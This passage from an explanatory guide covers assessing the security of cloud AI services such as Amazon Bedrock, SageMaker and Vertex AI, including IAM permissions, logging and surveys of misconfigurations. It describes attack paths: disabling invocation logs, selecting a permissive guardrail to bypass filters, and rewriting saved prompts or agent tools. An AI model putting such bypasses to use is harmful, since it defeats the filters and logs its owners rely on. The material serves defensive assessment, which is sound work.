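# Security Risks of Cloud-Hosted AI Services and How Practitioners Are Trained to Assess Them

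## What a cloud-hosted AI service is and how access to it is controlled

A cloud-hosted AI service is a machine-learning model, or a set of tools for building and running models, that a provider operates on its own computers and rents to customers over a network. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Many of the models they rent out are large language models, which generate an answer to a piece of text called a prompt. The customer decides who may use the model, what data goes to it and what actions its answers can trigger. Assessing the security of a service mostly means examining those decisions. Providers use different names for their controls, but the controls work similarly enough that AWS's can serve as the example.

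### Four arrangements

In a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the customer doesn't manage the machines that run the model. An application sends a prompt and gets an answer, and the customer pays for each token, or word fragment, that the model processes or generates. A machine-learning platform, such as Amazon SageMaker or much of Google's Vertex AI, is for organisations that train or adapt their own models, and it has more parts. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, a study from IBM's attack-simulation team, lists the main ones: notebooks in which data scientists write and run code, rented machines that do the training, a store for the files that training produces, and a registry that tracks which model versions are fit for production.

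An agent platform, such as AWS's Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, runs agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and carries them out through tools. Some customers prefer to run models themselves, so they rent a bare machine and install a self-hosted model server, software such as Ollama or vLLM that loads a downloaded model and answers requests to it.

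Providers call the division of security work between themselves and their customers shared responsibility. For a rented machine, AWS's *Shared responsibility* assigns AWS everything from the building up to and including the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one physical computer among several customers. The customer is responsible for the operating system, its patches, any other software and the firewall settings. On Bedrock, AWS handles more, and its *Data protection* leaves the customer responsible for its own content and the security configuration. On Azure AI services, Microsoft secures the underlying platform but shares responsibility for model design, tuning and integration with the customer.

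| Arrangement | The provider secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Managed model service | Buildings, machines, the software that runs the model | Identities and permissions, keys, prompts and documents, settings such as logging |
| Machine-learning platform | Buildings, machines, the underlying platform services | Identities and permissions, notebooks, training data, model files, network exposure |
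| Agent platform | Buildings, machines, the service that runs the agent | Identities and permissions, the agent's instructions, code and tools, the data it can reach |
| Self-hosted model server | Buildings, hardware, the virtualisation layer | Identities and permissions, operating system and patches, the server software and its login, firewall, model files |

The customer is responsible for identities and permissions in every row of the table. Microsoft advises organisations to start with ready-made AI products and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells ready-made products, but the table supports it.

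### One request, from application to bill

A hypothetical furniture shop has a chatbot on its website that answers visitors' typed questions about assembly. The chatbot program runs on a rented AWS machine and uses a model on Bedrock.

The program needs an identity that AWS recognises before it can pass the question on. Identity and access management (IAM) controls what each identity may do to which resources. The shop has given the machine a role, a cloud identity with its own permissions that a person, program or service can take on temporarily. The program signs its request using a secret key from the role's credentials, so AWS can verify the sender without the key crossing the network. The program could instead send an API key with the request, a string that Bedrock accepts from anyone who has a copy.

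The request goes to an endpoint, the network address at which a model or agent accepts requests. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists two kinds: bedrock-runtime, which AWS recommends for new applications, and bedrock-mantle, which adds features such as built-in web search. IAM checks every request against the policies that apply to the caller, which are documents that list permissions, so knowing the address isn't enough to gain access. If no policy allows this role to use this model, or if any policy forbids it, the request fails. Otherwise, Bedrock runs the model and returns the answer.

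The request may be recorded in two places. CloudTrail, AWS's general record of activity in an account, captures Bedrock calls as events, according to AWS's *Layer 3*, a chapter of its guidance on generative AI platforms. The invocation log is a separate record of requests to a model. Its fields include the time, the caller's role, the model and the token counts, and it can also include the prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. AWS leaves this log off by default. An organization that never turned it on can learn from CloudTrail that the chatbot's role called a model, but not what anyone asked.

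Even when the log is on, it covers only the bedrock-runtime endpoint. Guardrails, Bedrock's configurable content filters, are also available only there. A developer who moves the chatbot to bedrock-mantle to get web search therefore loses both, so an assessor has to find out which endpoint each application calls as well as whether logging is on.

Finally, AWS bills the shop for tokens at the same rate on both endpoints. On bedrock-runtime, it can attribute the usage to the role that made the call, but it cannot tell who was using the role. If a thief obtains the role's credentials, charges for the thief's prompts appear on the shop's bill as the chatbot's usage.

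### Using a model and configuring it

The chatbot's request only uses a model, but other requests change how Bedrock behaves for the whole account, and an assessor needs to distinguish between them. AWS sorts its actions into access levels: List, Read, Write, Permissions management and Tagging. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* classifies invoking a model as Read. It classifies deleting the logging configuration, altering a guardrail and changing how long the service retains data as Write.

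These labels can mislead. An administrator who grants an outside auditor every Read action on Bedrock, expecting the account to be harmless, also lets the auditor run models at the company's expense. Invoking an agent is also classed as a Read action, although an agent may alter records through its tools.

One configuration request can affect every later request that uses a model. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use them only if they had agreed to share their account's prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30 days, with possible human review. *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, an angry post from the security analyst firm Securosis, pointed out that a single account-wide call gave that consent. Pydantic, which makes a software library for calling models, now documents a newer mode called aws_review for the Claude Fable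 models and treats the June mode as a legacy option. Retention is still an account setting, so a developer can't tell from the chatbot's code what happens to the prompts.

Some configuration requests, such as creating an agent or starting a job that customises a model, need an extra permission called iam:PassRole. This permission lets the caller give a service a role to act with. Because the role may have wider permissions than the caller, PassRole is often involved in privilege escalation, which means using the permissions one has to gain permissions one was not given.

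### Roles and policies

AWS's *IAM roles* describes two policies that govern a role. The trust policy names who may take on the role, and the permissions policy sets out what the holder may do. A role has no password or permanent key. Whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials, which expire after at most 12 hours, and gives up their own permissions while using the role. An ordinary user's access key stays valid until somebody disables it, so a copy left in a forgotten file can still work years later.

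The furniture shop's role might have this permissions policy, written in JSON, a text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "AnswerCustomers",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/amazon.nova-lite-v1:0"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadManuals",
      "Effect": "Allow",
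      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-manuals/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "TemporaryDebugging",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:*",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

"Version" gives the edition of the policy language, not the date somebody wrote the policy. "Statement" opens the list of permissions. Each entry has a "Sid", which is only a label, and an "Effect", which is either Allow or Deny. No line names the role because the shop attaches the policy directly to it.

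In AnswerCustomers, the "Action" line names the service before the colon and the operation after it. The "Resource" line is an Amazon Resource Name, the full address of a resource in AWS. It gives the service, the region and the model. A customer's account number would go between the two adjacent colons, but that space is empty because the model doesn't belong to a customer. AnswerCustomers lets the chatbot use this one model in this one region.

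ReadManuals lets the chatbot fetch files from S3, Amazon's file store. The star is a wildcard that matches any text, so the line covers every file in the example-manuals container and nothing outside it. TemporaryDebugging has a star for both the operation and the resource, so it allows every Bedrock action on every resource. AWS needs only one statement to allow a request, so the limit in AnswerCustomers has no effect. The chatbot's role can call the most expensive model on offer, delete the guardrails and switch off the invocation log. It might not be able to switch the log back on, because setting up the log can require PassRole, which "bedrock:*" does not include.

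Such lines often begin as a quick fix. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of its guidance on agents, lists among common mistakes widening a program's permissions after an access error and never removing the extra ones. Deleting the statement restores least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. A company can also limit permissions across many accounts with a service control policy. A Deny in such a policy overrides any Allow in a lower-level policy.

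Wildcard permissions on Amazon Bedrock now grant more access than they used to. Administrators once had to enable each model by hand, but AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* announced the end of that step, which leaves IAM and organisation-wide policies as the main control. Anthropic's models still require a one-time form. One sample policy in the announcement allows "bedrock:*" on every resource and then denies the invocation of all but a few approved models. This restricts which models people can use but not the configuration actions, so an assessor who checked only the list of models would pass it. A wildcard is not always a fault, since AWS instructs customers to use one for actions that cannot be limited to individual resources.

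The chatbot program gets its role's credentials from the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can fetch temporary credentials for the identity attached to it. On AWS the address is 169.254.169.254, and AWS notes that only software on the machine itself can reach it. Developers therefore don't have to store keys in their code. However, many web programs fetch addresses that their users supply, so an outsider who supplies the metadata address may get the role's credentials in reply.

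The second version of the service, which AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* covers, makes this harder. The caller must first get a session token with a different kind of request, then attach it to the next one. A program that only fetches addresses usually cannot do this, but someone who can run code on the machine can. Google Cloud also has a metadata server, which gives programs an access token for the machine's service account, Google's name for an identity that belongs to software.

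### What AI adds, and what it leaves alone

A stolen key to a model is valuable immediately because each request consumes tokens that the owner pays for, whereas a thief with an ordinary cloud key must first start machines or copy files. This has given rise to LLMjacking, the use of someone else's paid or self-hosted model without permission.

Models and training data are also valuable enough to steal. A competitor who steals a model avoids the cost of training one, and Hawkins points out that a fraudster with a copy of a bank's fraud-detection model can practise against it. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* explains that a model cannot control which users see the data it has absorbed, as a database can with individual records. AWS therefore advises treating a model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data it was trained on, and letting only people cleared for that data query it.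 Removing a record completely requires retraining the model without it.

Agents make it harder to establish who is acting. A clerk who is allowed to see only one customer's orders can ask an agent whose role can read all of them. Unless the agent passes on the clerk's identity and the order database checks it, the agent's permissions determine which orders the database returns.

The rest is familiar cloud security. Wiz, which sells tools for finding AI misconfigurations, argues in *AI Misconfigurations* that these faults mostly compound existing cloud risks and seldom create new ones. Hawkins offers better evidence, describing seven attack scenarios that the IBM team has simulated for clients. All seven rely on valid credentials, taken from sources such as a phishing message, a shared drive or a public code repository. The testers chose the attacks, so the list does not show how often real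 intruders work this way, but an intruder could get into a non-AI system, such as payroll, by the same route.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

Many practitioners learn to find these faults by playing capture the flag (CTF), a security game in which players earn points by exploiting planted weaknesses to recover secret strings called flags. The organisers build a vulnerable-by-design environment, a system with deliberate weaknesses for practice, and hide a flag where only someone who has found the weakness can read it. They could build a small environment around the furniture shop's policy. Players would receive the chatbot's credentials, and the flag would sit in a prompt that the shop has saved in Bedrock. AnswerCustomers and ReadManuals give no access to saved prompts, but a player who notices TemporaryDebugging can list them, open the right one and submit the flag, which shows that the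 player understood what the two stars allow.

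## Setting the scope and listing the AI assets

In a real assessment, the assessor and the owner of the cloud accounts have to agree in writing on what may be attacked. They also have to check those limits against the provider's rules, because other customers share the provider's machines. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers set the limits for the players in advance.

### Permission, provider rules and spending

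An outside tester on Azure needs explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources, and Microsoft wants the service agreement to record it before testing begins. The authorisation should name the accounts, the dates and the kinds of test. The tester should keep it at hand because Azure's automated abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate work, and the tester then has to reply with the authorisation and a description of the testing.

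None of the three largest providers generally asks for notice of an ordinary penetration test, in which a tester attacks a customer's own systems with the customer's consent, but they forbid different things. Microsoft bans any attempt to overload a system and any use of other people's credentials, even ones that have leaked publicly, so a tester who finds another company's model key in a public code repository may not try it. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* requires tests to follow the company's acceptable use policy and affect only the customer's own projects. AWS forbids tests of its services themselves, as opposed to what a customer has built on them. It also asks customers to submit a request form for simulated phishing, capture-the-flag events and red-team exercises, which imitate a real intruder.

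AWS's rules are less clear for AI services. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows testing without approval only for "listed services", and the copy of that list published by the testing firm Cobalt includes neither Bedrock nor SageMaker. Reading an account's own settings is ordinary use, but a tester who plans to attack a Bedrock agent should ask AWS first.

Tests that use hostile prompts can also break the provider's rules. AWS prohibits customers from intentionally circumventing safety filters, and its policy states no exception for testing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers look for violations, and AWS may suspend access if nobody answers the questions it sends to the account's registered e-mail address, so the assessor should find out who reads that mailbox. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* is more permissive.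 It encourages attempts to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) but forbids extracting training data or the model itself.

The written scope also needs a spending limit. Torkura (2026) points out in *Effective Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that Bedrock has none by default. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells simulated cloud attacks. If a model costs $15 per million tokens generated, a test script that requests five 2,000-token answers every second will generate 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $540. Left running for a weekend, it would cost almost $26,000. A billing alert arrives after the money is spent, so the script should count its own tokens and stop at the agreed limit.

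### Which accounts to include

AWS advises customers to put generative AI applications in a separate organisational unit (a group of accounts under common rules). An assessor can start with that unit but should check other accounts too, because thieves have run models in accounts whose owners had never used AI. A sensible compromise is to check the bills and activity records of every account in every region, and to examine settings in detail only where AI is found.

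### Finding AI that nobody declared

Asking teams what they run will miss some AI assets. In 2026 Tenable, which sells cloud security scanners, reported that 70% of organisations had at least one third-party software package for AI or for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Often no central security team oversaw these packages.

Undeclared AI usually leaves traces. Token charges appear on the bill, and CloudTrail can show calls to Bedrock. A role whose trust policy lets SageMaker assume it suggests that somebody at least planned to use SageMaker. On rented machines, the assessor can look for model servers such as Ollama and for very large model files. Machines with graphics processors are a good place to start because they are expensive and many of them run AI.

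Assessors can also search source code for AI services, though keyword searches produce many false leads. In *MLmisFinder*, Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) identify a program's cloud provider from its software libraries, such as boto3 for AWS, azureml for Azure and vertexai for Google Cloud. But boto3 serves all of AWS, so many programs without AI also use it. For *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025) examined 377 GitHub projects found by keyword search and kept 87. They discarded demonstrations, providers' own toolkits and projects that only mentioned a service. An assessor should keep the demonstrations, since a forgotten one can still hold a working key.

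When a team buys AI directly from a company such as OpenAI, a key may be the only trace in the organisation's own systems. Orca Security's *2024 State of AI Security Report* (2024) found an exposed OpenAI key at 20% of the organisations that used OpenAI. Of the exposed keys, 81% were in a repository's commit history, the record of earlier versions of the code. Deleting a key from the current file leaves it in that history, so the assessor has to search the history as well as the current files.

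Providers now automate part of this work. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a new inventory in Security Hub, the AWS service that collects security findings. The inventory lists Bedrock models, SageMaker endpoints and AgentCore agents, and maps each to the networks, permissions and data it depends on. A copy of Ollama on a rented machine and a key to another company's model both fall outside these three groups.

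### What the inventory must hold

| Asset | What to record | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Version, maker, any data used to adapt them | Bedrock, model registries, file stores, disks of rented machines |
| Endpoints | Address, login, whether the internet can reach them | Lists in the AI services, firewall rules, application settings |
| Notebooks | Users, role, administrator rights, internet access | SageMaker, Vertex AI Workbench, rented machines |
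| Agents | Instructions, tools, role, any code interpreter | Bedrock, AgentCore, application code |
| Data stores | Sensitivity, who can read and who can write | Training files, document collections, agent memory, invocation logs |
| Keys | Owner, age, expiry date, permissions | IAM, secrets managers, code and its history |
| Gateways | Permitted callers, the models or tools behind them, stored keys | AgentCore, API management services, rented machines |

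A gateway is a program that receives requests and passes them on to models or tools. It should have its own row in the asset list because it may hold the credentials for all of them.

Each asset also needs a named owner and a list of the identities it uses, and one Bedrock application can use many. Torkura lists API keys and separate roles for the agent, the knowledge base (the documents the agent searches), the functions that carry out the agent's actions and the jobs that customise a model. If developers reuse one role for all these components, an intruder who takes over one of them gets the permissions of the rest.

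### Choosing a checklist

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes two relevant lists. Its top ten for machine learning covers attacks on models, such as data poisoning, where someone tampers with training data so that the model learns something wrong. Its top ten for language-model applications covers the programs around the models, and includes excessive agency, where an agent can do more than its task requires, and unbounded consumption, where nothing limits how much callers can use. MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a numbered catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Prompt injection, in which hostile text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, is AML.T0051.

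These lists help an assessor think of attacks and describe them in terms that others recognise, but they don't identify the faulty setting in an account. Orca assigned all ten machine-learning risks to its chapter on misconfigurations, so an assessor can't use the labels to tell one misconfiguration from another. When Torkura mapped the parts of Bedrock to published lists, he took the entries for account manipulation and disabled logging from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

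AWS's sample assessment tool checks settings. Its *Security Checks Reference* describes 51 checks, 25 for SageMaker and 13 each for Bedrock and AgentCore. The developer guide, *AI/ML Security Assessment Framework*, gives the total as 52 and explains that the tool can run across many accounts.

On 30 June 2026 AWS also added an AI standard to Security Hub, which evaluates resources continuously. AWS's *AI Security Best Practices standard in Security Hub CSPM* lists 20 controls in the edition for its European sovereign cloud, only one of them for Bedrock itself. None checks who may call a model or whether invocation logging is on. For an organisation that mainly uses Bedrock, the sample tool covers more.

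### What a pass proves

AWS publishes a sample report that the tool produced for one account, and several of its results need careful reading.

Check BR-01 looks for roles with AmazonBedrockFullAccess, a ready-made AWS policy. It found none in the sample account, which proves only that no role there has a policy of that name. The assessor still has to read the policies, because BR-01, as AWS describes it, would miss the furniture shop's TemporaryDebugging statement, which is in a policy the shop wrote itself.

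SM-23 checks whether anyone monitors a model for drift, a change in the incoming data that can make its answers less accurate. The sample account passed because it had no endpoints in service to monitor. AWS's reference reserves the result "N/A" for such cases, and another check, SM-12, returns "N/A" when it finds no endpoints. Someone who counted the passes would credit the account with monitoring it doesn't have.

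BR-04 checks that the invocation log is on. A pass is useful, but it doesn't cover the bedrock-mantle endpoint or show that anyone reads the entries.

A failed check can also mislead. The sample account received a high-severity failure on AC-08 because it had no private network connection for AgentCore, but the other checks found no AgentCore agents, memory or gateways in the account. The report recommends fixing high-severity findings within seven days, so a team following this advice would prioritize protecting traffic that may not exist. Another check flagged two roles with unused AgentCore permissions, but judging by their names, these roles belong to the assessment tool.

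The severity ratings are also inconsistent. The reference rates missing CloudTrail records for Bedrock as medium and missing guardrails as high, while the sample report reverses the two ratings. AWS advises adjusting severity to the environment.

### What surveys of customer accounts found

Much of the published evidence on how common these faults are comes from companies that sell scanners. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organisations with Vertex AI notebooks had at least one using the default Compute Engine service account. Google Cloud provides this account for rented machines, and Tenable considers it over-privileged. Anyone who can run code in such a notebook can act with the account's permissions.

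For its report, Tenable used data its own products had collected from customers on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud between December 2022 and November 2024, according to AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures*. The article quotes the report's finding that, among organisations that had set up S3 buckets (storage containers) for Bedrock training data, 14.3% had at least one without Block Public Access. In its press release, Tenable applied the figure to all organisations using Bedrock, a wider group. Block Public Access stops other settings from opening a bucket to the internet, so a bucket without it isn't necessarily open. Only 5% of organisations that had configured Bedrock had a training bucket with overly broad permissions.

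Orca's report is older and uses data collected from five cloud providers between January and August 2024. Orca found that 98% of organisations using SageMaker had left root access on for at least one notebook, which gives users full administrator rights over the notebook's machine. Tenable's figure was 90.5%. Both figures are probably high because root access is on by default. The difference between them doesn't show an improvement, since the periods overlap and the customers differ. Orca also found that only 4% had a notebook whose role gave it administrator rights over the cloud account, which is much more dangerous.

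Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles that AWS's AI services could assume and that carried critical or high excess permissions. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) adds that 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of Bedrock agent roles were inactive. Doyle's *Tenable warns AI adoption is outpacing governance as cloud exposure risks surge* (2026) reports that the AI data ran to December 2025. The 2025 report measured different faults, so these figures can't be used to judge whether matters have improved since then. Inactive roles give an assessor an easy early task, since deleting one rarely disrupts anything, provided its owner confirms that no yearly job needs it.

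The companies that ran these surveys stand to gain from alarming results. Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* acknowledges that the research helps develop its product, and the 2026 article ends with a sales pitch for it. They also sampled their own customers, who may take more care than most organisations or may have bought a scanner because they had problems, so it is hard to know whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

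The phrase "at least one" also makes faults look more common than they are. Suppose one notebook in ten has a certain fault, independently of the others. An organisation with one notebook has a 10% chance of being counted, while an organisation with 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, although its notebooks are no worse. Such surveys are good evidence of which defaults people leave unchanged, and so of where to look first, but poor evidence of how likely any particular notebook is to be unsafe.

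In a 2025 academic study, Ben Amor and colleagues, who have no scanner to sell, catalogued 20 misuses of machine-learning cloud services and found 290 instances in 87 GitHub projects. They then surveyed 50 practitioners, 31% of whom reported mishandled request limits in most of their projects. The misuses mostly harm quality, speed or cost, as when a team sets no rule for stopping a training run that no longer improves the model. None concerns excessive permissions or exposed endpoints. The researchers excluded faults that apply to cloud services in general, which would rule out most access faults.

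Their 2026 tool, MLmisFinder, detects seven of the misuses automatically. It found no proper drift monitoring in 97% of 817 systems. The tool reads only source code and configuration files, so it could miss monitoring that a team had set up on the provider's website. The catalogue is most useful to a security assessor as a way to sort results. AWS's sample tool also checks for drift monitoring and for at least two machines behind each endpoint. The assessor can pass findings like these to the engineering team while dealing with access.

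### Ranking findings by attack path

The assessor now has a long list of faults, many of them harmless alone. Orca found that 62% of organisations had deployed an AI software package with a known vulnerability, but only 0.2% of those vulnerabilities had a public exploit, a ready-made way to attack them. Tenable's *Cloud Security Risk Report 2025* (2025) looked for combinations of faults in cloud systems generally and found that 29% of organisations had a workload, such as a rented machine, that was at once open to the public, critically vulnerable and highly privileged.

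Such combinations form an attack path, a chain of weaknesses that leads from a starting point to something valuable. Suppose the furniture shop lets an intern open a shared SageMaker notebook to practise on public sample data. The notebook's role can also read the shop's customer orders, because a colleague once used it to train a model that predicts returns. Code in the notebook runs with that role, so the intern can read every customer's orders, and so can anyone who steals the intern's password. An assessor who considered the intern's access and the role's unneeded permission separately might reasonably rate each as minor, since the intern appears to have access only to a practice notebook and the role appears to be on a machine that outsiders can't open.

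Wiz's *What is Azure penetration testing?* describes a similar chain. Without exploiting a software flaw, a user who was allowed to run commands on a machine could take on the machine's identity, open a store of secrets and retrieve the password to a production database.

To rank attack paths, the assessor writes down where each one starts, what it reaches and which permissions it needs. Paths that start from the open internet or an ordinary employee's account and end at customer data or a production model come first. A path that only an administrator could follow can usually wait, because the administrator already has access to what it reaches.

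The best fix is often the one that blocks the most attack paths. Removing the role's access to the orders stops anyone from reading them through the notebook, whereas taking the notebook away from the intern stops only the intern. The assessor should then try to read an order from the notebook, in case a second policy still allows it.

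## Checking which users and roles can use or change the models

The furniture shop's intern could read customer orders because a notebook's role still had a permission it no longer needed. In a permission review, the assessor looks for such unneeded permissions across the whole account. For each identity, the assessor records which models it can use and, separately, which models or settings it can change.

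### How to review permissions

The assessor starts by listing identities, including those the provider created, which are easier to miss than employees and applications. On Google Cloud, these include service agents, which Google creates and manages so that its services can act in a customer's project. To see them in the console, the assessor has to tick a box labelled "Include Google-provided role grants", according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. Agent Platform is Google's new name for Vertex AI, although the permissions still begin with "aiplatform".

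The assessor then works out what each identity can do, which a single policy rarely shows. On AWS, a user's permissions come from policies on the user, on the user's groups and on resources such as storage containers. The assessor also has to add the permissions of every role the user can take on. AWS's policy simulator can test whether a set of policies allows an action without carrying it out.

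On Google Cloud, a role granted on a project covers everything in the project, while a role granted on one endpoint covers only that endpoint. Google Cloud warns that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than people need, and recommends custom roles. For example, a custom role with only the `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` permission, granted on one endpoint, lets a program get predictions from a model but not change the endpoint.

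Next, the assessor looks for permissions that let a user gain stronger ones. The most obvious is the right to edit IAM policies. Anyone who can start a job, choose its role and supply its code can also act with that role's permissions. So can anyone who can replace the code of a program that already has a strong role. Replacing code doesn't require iam:PassRole, the permission to give a role to a service, so an assessor who searches only for PassRole will miss it.

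Finally, the assessor compares the permissions each identity has with those it has used. AWS's IAM reports when a role last used each service and, for many services, each action. The report leaves out iam:PassRole because passing a role isn't a separate request. To find out which roles people have passed, the assessor has to search CloudTrail for the requests that created jobs and notebooks. Usage alone doesn't show whether an identity should keep a permission, because an idle permission, like an idle role, may be needed for a yearly job, and heavy use may come from someone with stolen credentials.

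### Default roles and notebooks

The TemporaryDebugging statement in the shop's chatbot policy is easy to spot because the shop wrote it, but broad permissions in a provider's ready-made policies are easier to overlook, especially when a setup wizard attaches them.

SageMaker groups notebooks and other tools into domains, which organisations can use to separate teams. Its Quick Setup option creates a role for each new domain and gives it a ready-made policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) showed that this policy let a user cross from one domain to another. From a notebook in the first domain, the user listed the account's roles and picked one that belonged to another domain. The user then created a new notebook with that role and opened it through a link that SageMaker generated. Code in the new notebook could access the same data as the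 other team.

The policy stopped users from altering domains and user profiles, but not notebook instances. Its PassRole statement also covered every role in the account that SageMaker could assume. PassRole is as dangerous as the most powerful role it covers, so the assessor should list those roles before rating the risk.

A second ready-made policy, AmazonSageMakerPipelinesIntegrations, could lead to control of the whole account. It let a notebook user create a function in AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request, if the function's name contained "sagemaker". The user could give the function any role that Lambda was allowed to use. Palo Alto Networks found such a role in accounts whose owners had connected Databricks, a data-processing platform. Databricks' setup template had given the role full control of IAM, so a function with that role could make the user an administrator.

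Some of the permissions had little to do with training models. AmazonSageMakerFullAccess let users add accounts to any Cognito user pool, a directory of people who can log in to an application. SageMaker needs this permission to manage teams that label training data, but the policy didn't limit it to those teams' user pools. If another application's user pool had groups with IAM roles, a notebook user could create an account there, add it to every group and get the roles' credentials.

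Amazon replied that customers who follow its guidance can avoid these problems. Quick Setup is meant for a single user and, according to the article, isn't recommended for production use in a company. That is a fair answer for a company starting now, but it doesn't help one whose early experiment has become a production system. AWS can edit its ready-made policies at any time, so an assessor should read the current text before reporting a fault found in 2024.

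A user with root access to a shared notebook could also alter software that the next person will run. Turning off root access prevents this, but code in the notebook still runs with the permissions of the notebook's role, so the assessor has to narrow those too.

Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* describes Colab Enterprise notebooks that run with the credentials of the person using them, so an intern gets only an intern's access. But if an administrator opens a colleague's notebook and runs hostile code in it, that code gets an administrator's access.

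### What an intruder can change on Bedrock

In March 2026, XM Cyber, which sells software for mapping attack paths, described eight ways to attack Bedrock in an article for The Hacker News. The table groups them under six headings because two concern knowledge bases and two concern agents.

| What the intruder targets | Permissions behind the attack | What the intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration; s3:DeleteObject or logs:DeleteLogStream | Future prompts and answers; the chance to erase evidence |
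| Knowledge bases | s3:GetObject on the source files; the right to read and decrypt stored secrets; bedrock:GetKnowledgeBase | The documents themselves; passwords for connected systems; a way into the search index |
| Agents | bedrock:UpdateAgent or bedrock:CreateAgent, with bedrock:CreateAgentActionGroup to add tools; lambda:UpdateFunctionCode or lambda:PublishLayer | Control of the agent's instructions, or of the code behind its tools |
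| Flows | bedrock:UpdateFlow | A copy of the data passing through; the removal of business checks |
| Guardrails | bedrock:UpdateGuardrail or bedrock:DeleteGuardrail | Weaker content filters, or none |
| Prompts | bedrock:UpdatePrompt | Control of the instructions in every application that uses the saved prompt |

Each of the eight attacks starts with an identity that already has the necessary permission, and none depends on a flaw in Bedrock. The article reports no real victims. XM Cyber calls the starting permissions "low-level", but this understates some of them, because a person who can rewrite a production agent already has considerable power. The list is most useful as a set of permissions to search for and justify one by one.

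The article describes Bedrock as logging every model interaction, but if an account has never turned on the invocation log, an intruder would find no logged prompts to read. An intruder with permission to configure logging could still turn the log on and send it to a storage container they can open. The assessor should therefore check who has this permission, even if nobody uses the log.

A flow is a fixed sequence of steps around a model. Suppose the furniture shop's refund flow has a condition that sends any refund above $200 to a manager. An intruder with the bedrock:UpdateFlow permission could delete that condition. They could also add a step that copies each customer's message elsewhere, and the flow would still work normally. An intruder who can edit a saved prompt could add an instruction to link to their website. The chatbot could then start doing so without a code release, so a team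 that monitors only code releases wouldn't notice.

How quickly such a change reaches customers depends on whether the application uses a working draft or a saved version in Bedrock. Developers can save numbered versions of agents, flows, guardrails and prompts. Later edits affect only the draft, so an application that uses version 3 of a prompt continues to get version 3. An assessor should note which applications use drafts and who can switch an application to a new version. For agents and flows, the permissions that allow this switch are bedrock:UpdateAgentAlias and bedrock:UpdateFlowAlias.

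A search for permissions that begin with "bedrock:" would miss the attacks through Lambda. An agent's tools often run as Lambda functions, and an intruder who replaces a function's code controls the tool without changing the agent. The search also has to use AWS's exact permission names. For example, the action that XM Cyber calls lambda:PublishLayer is lambda:PublishLayerVersion in IAM. This action only uploads a new package of shared code, so the intruder also needs lambda:UpdateFunctionConfiguration to make an existing function use it.

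An intruder can use secrets stored in AWS to get into systems outside it. *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* (Parizer and Peleg, 2026), a talk by two researchers at the security company Varonis, describes an agent that reaches Bedrock through LiteLLM, a gateway program, and searches documents in Microsoft's SharePoint. AWS stores the knowledge base's SharePoint login as a secret. An intruder who gets in through a compromised software package can read the secret if the agent's role, or the role of the machine it runs on, has too many permissions. If the login also has too many permissions, the intruder can use it to reach other Microsoft systems. The speakers recommend adding an explicit Deny to the secret's own policy. The rule should exempt the knowledge base's role, and it will still block other roles if somebody later gives one of them permission to read every secret in the account.

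Parizer and Peleg also found a way to bypass a guardrail without changing it. In their example, a company has a strict guardrail in its production account and a permissive one in its development account, and its policies let every account in the organisation use either. A caller in production can therefore choose the permissive one. Checking who can update or delete the production guardrail wouldn't reveal this. An AWS IAM policy can prevent it by using the bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier condition to let production roles call a model only with the approved guardrail.

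Few running applications need to change any of these settings. The shop's chatbot only needs to call a model and read manuals. If a separate role publishes new prompts and agents, an intruder who takes over the chatbot can't change them.

### Service agents on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, researchers have repeatedly gained extra permissions by running code on a machine that belongs to a Google service. The code requests credentials from the metadata service and receives those of a service agent, which often has more permissions than the person who supplied the code.

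*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, described two such faults in Vertex AI. To exploit the first, a user needed only aiplatform.customJobs.create, the permission to start a custom training job. The job ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, which could read, write and delete files in all the project's storage and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

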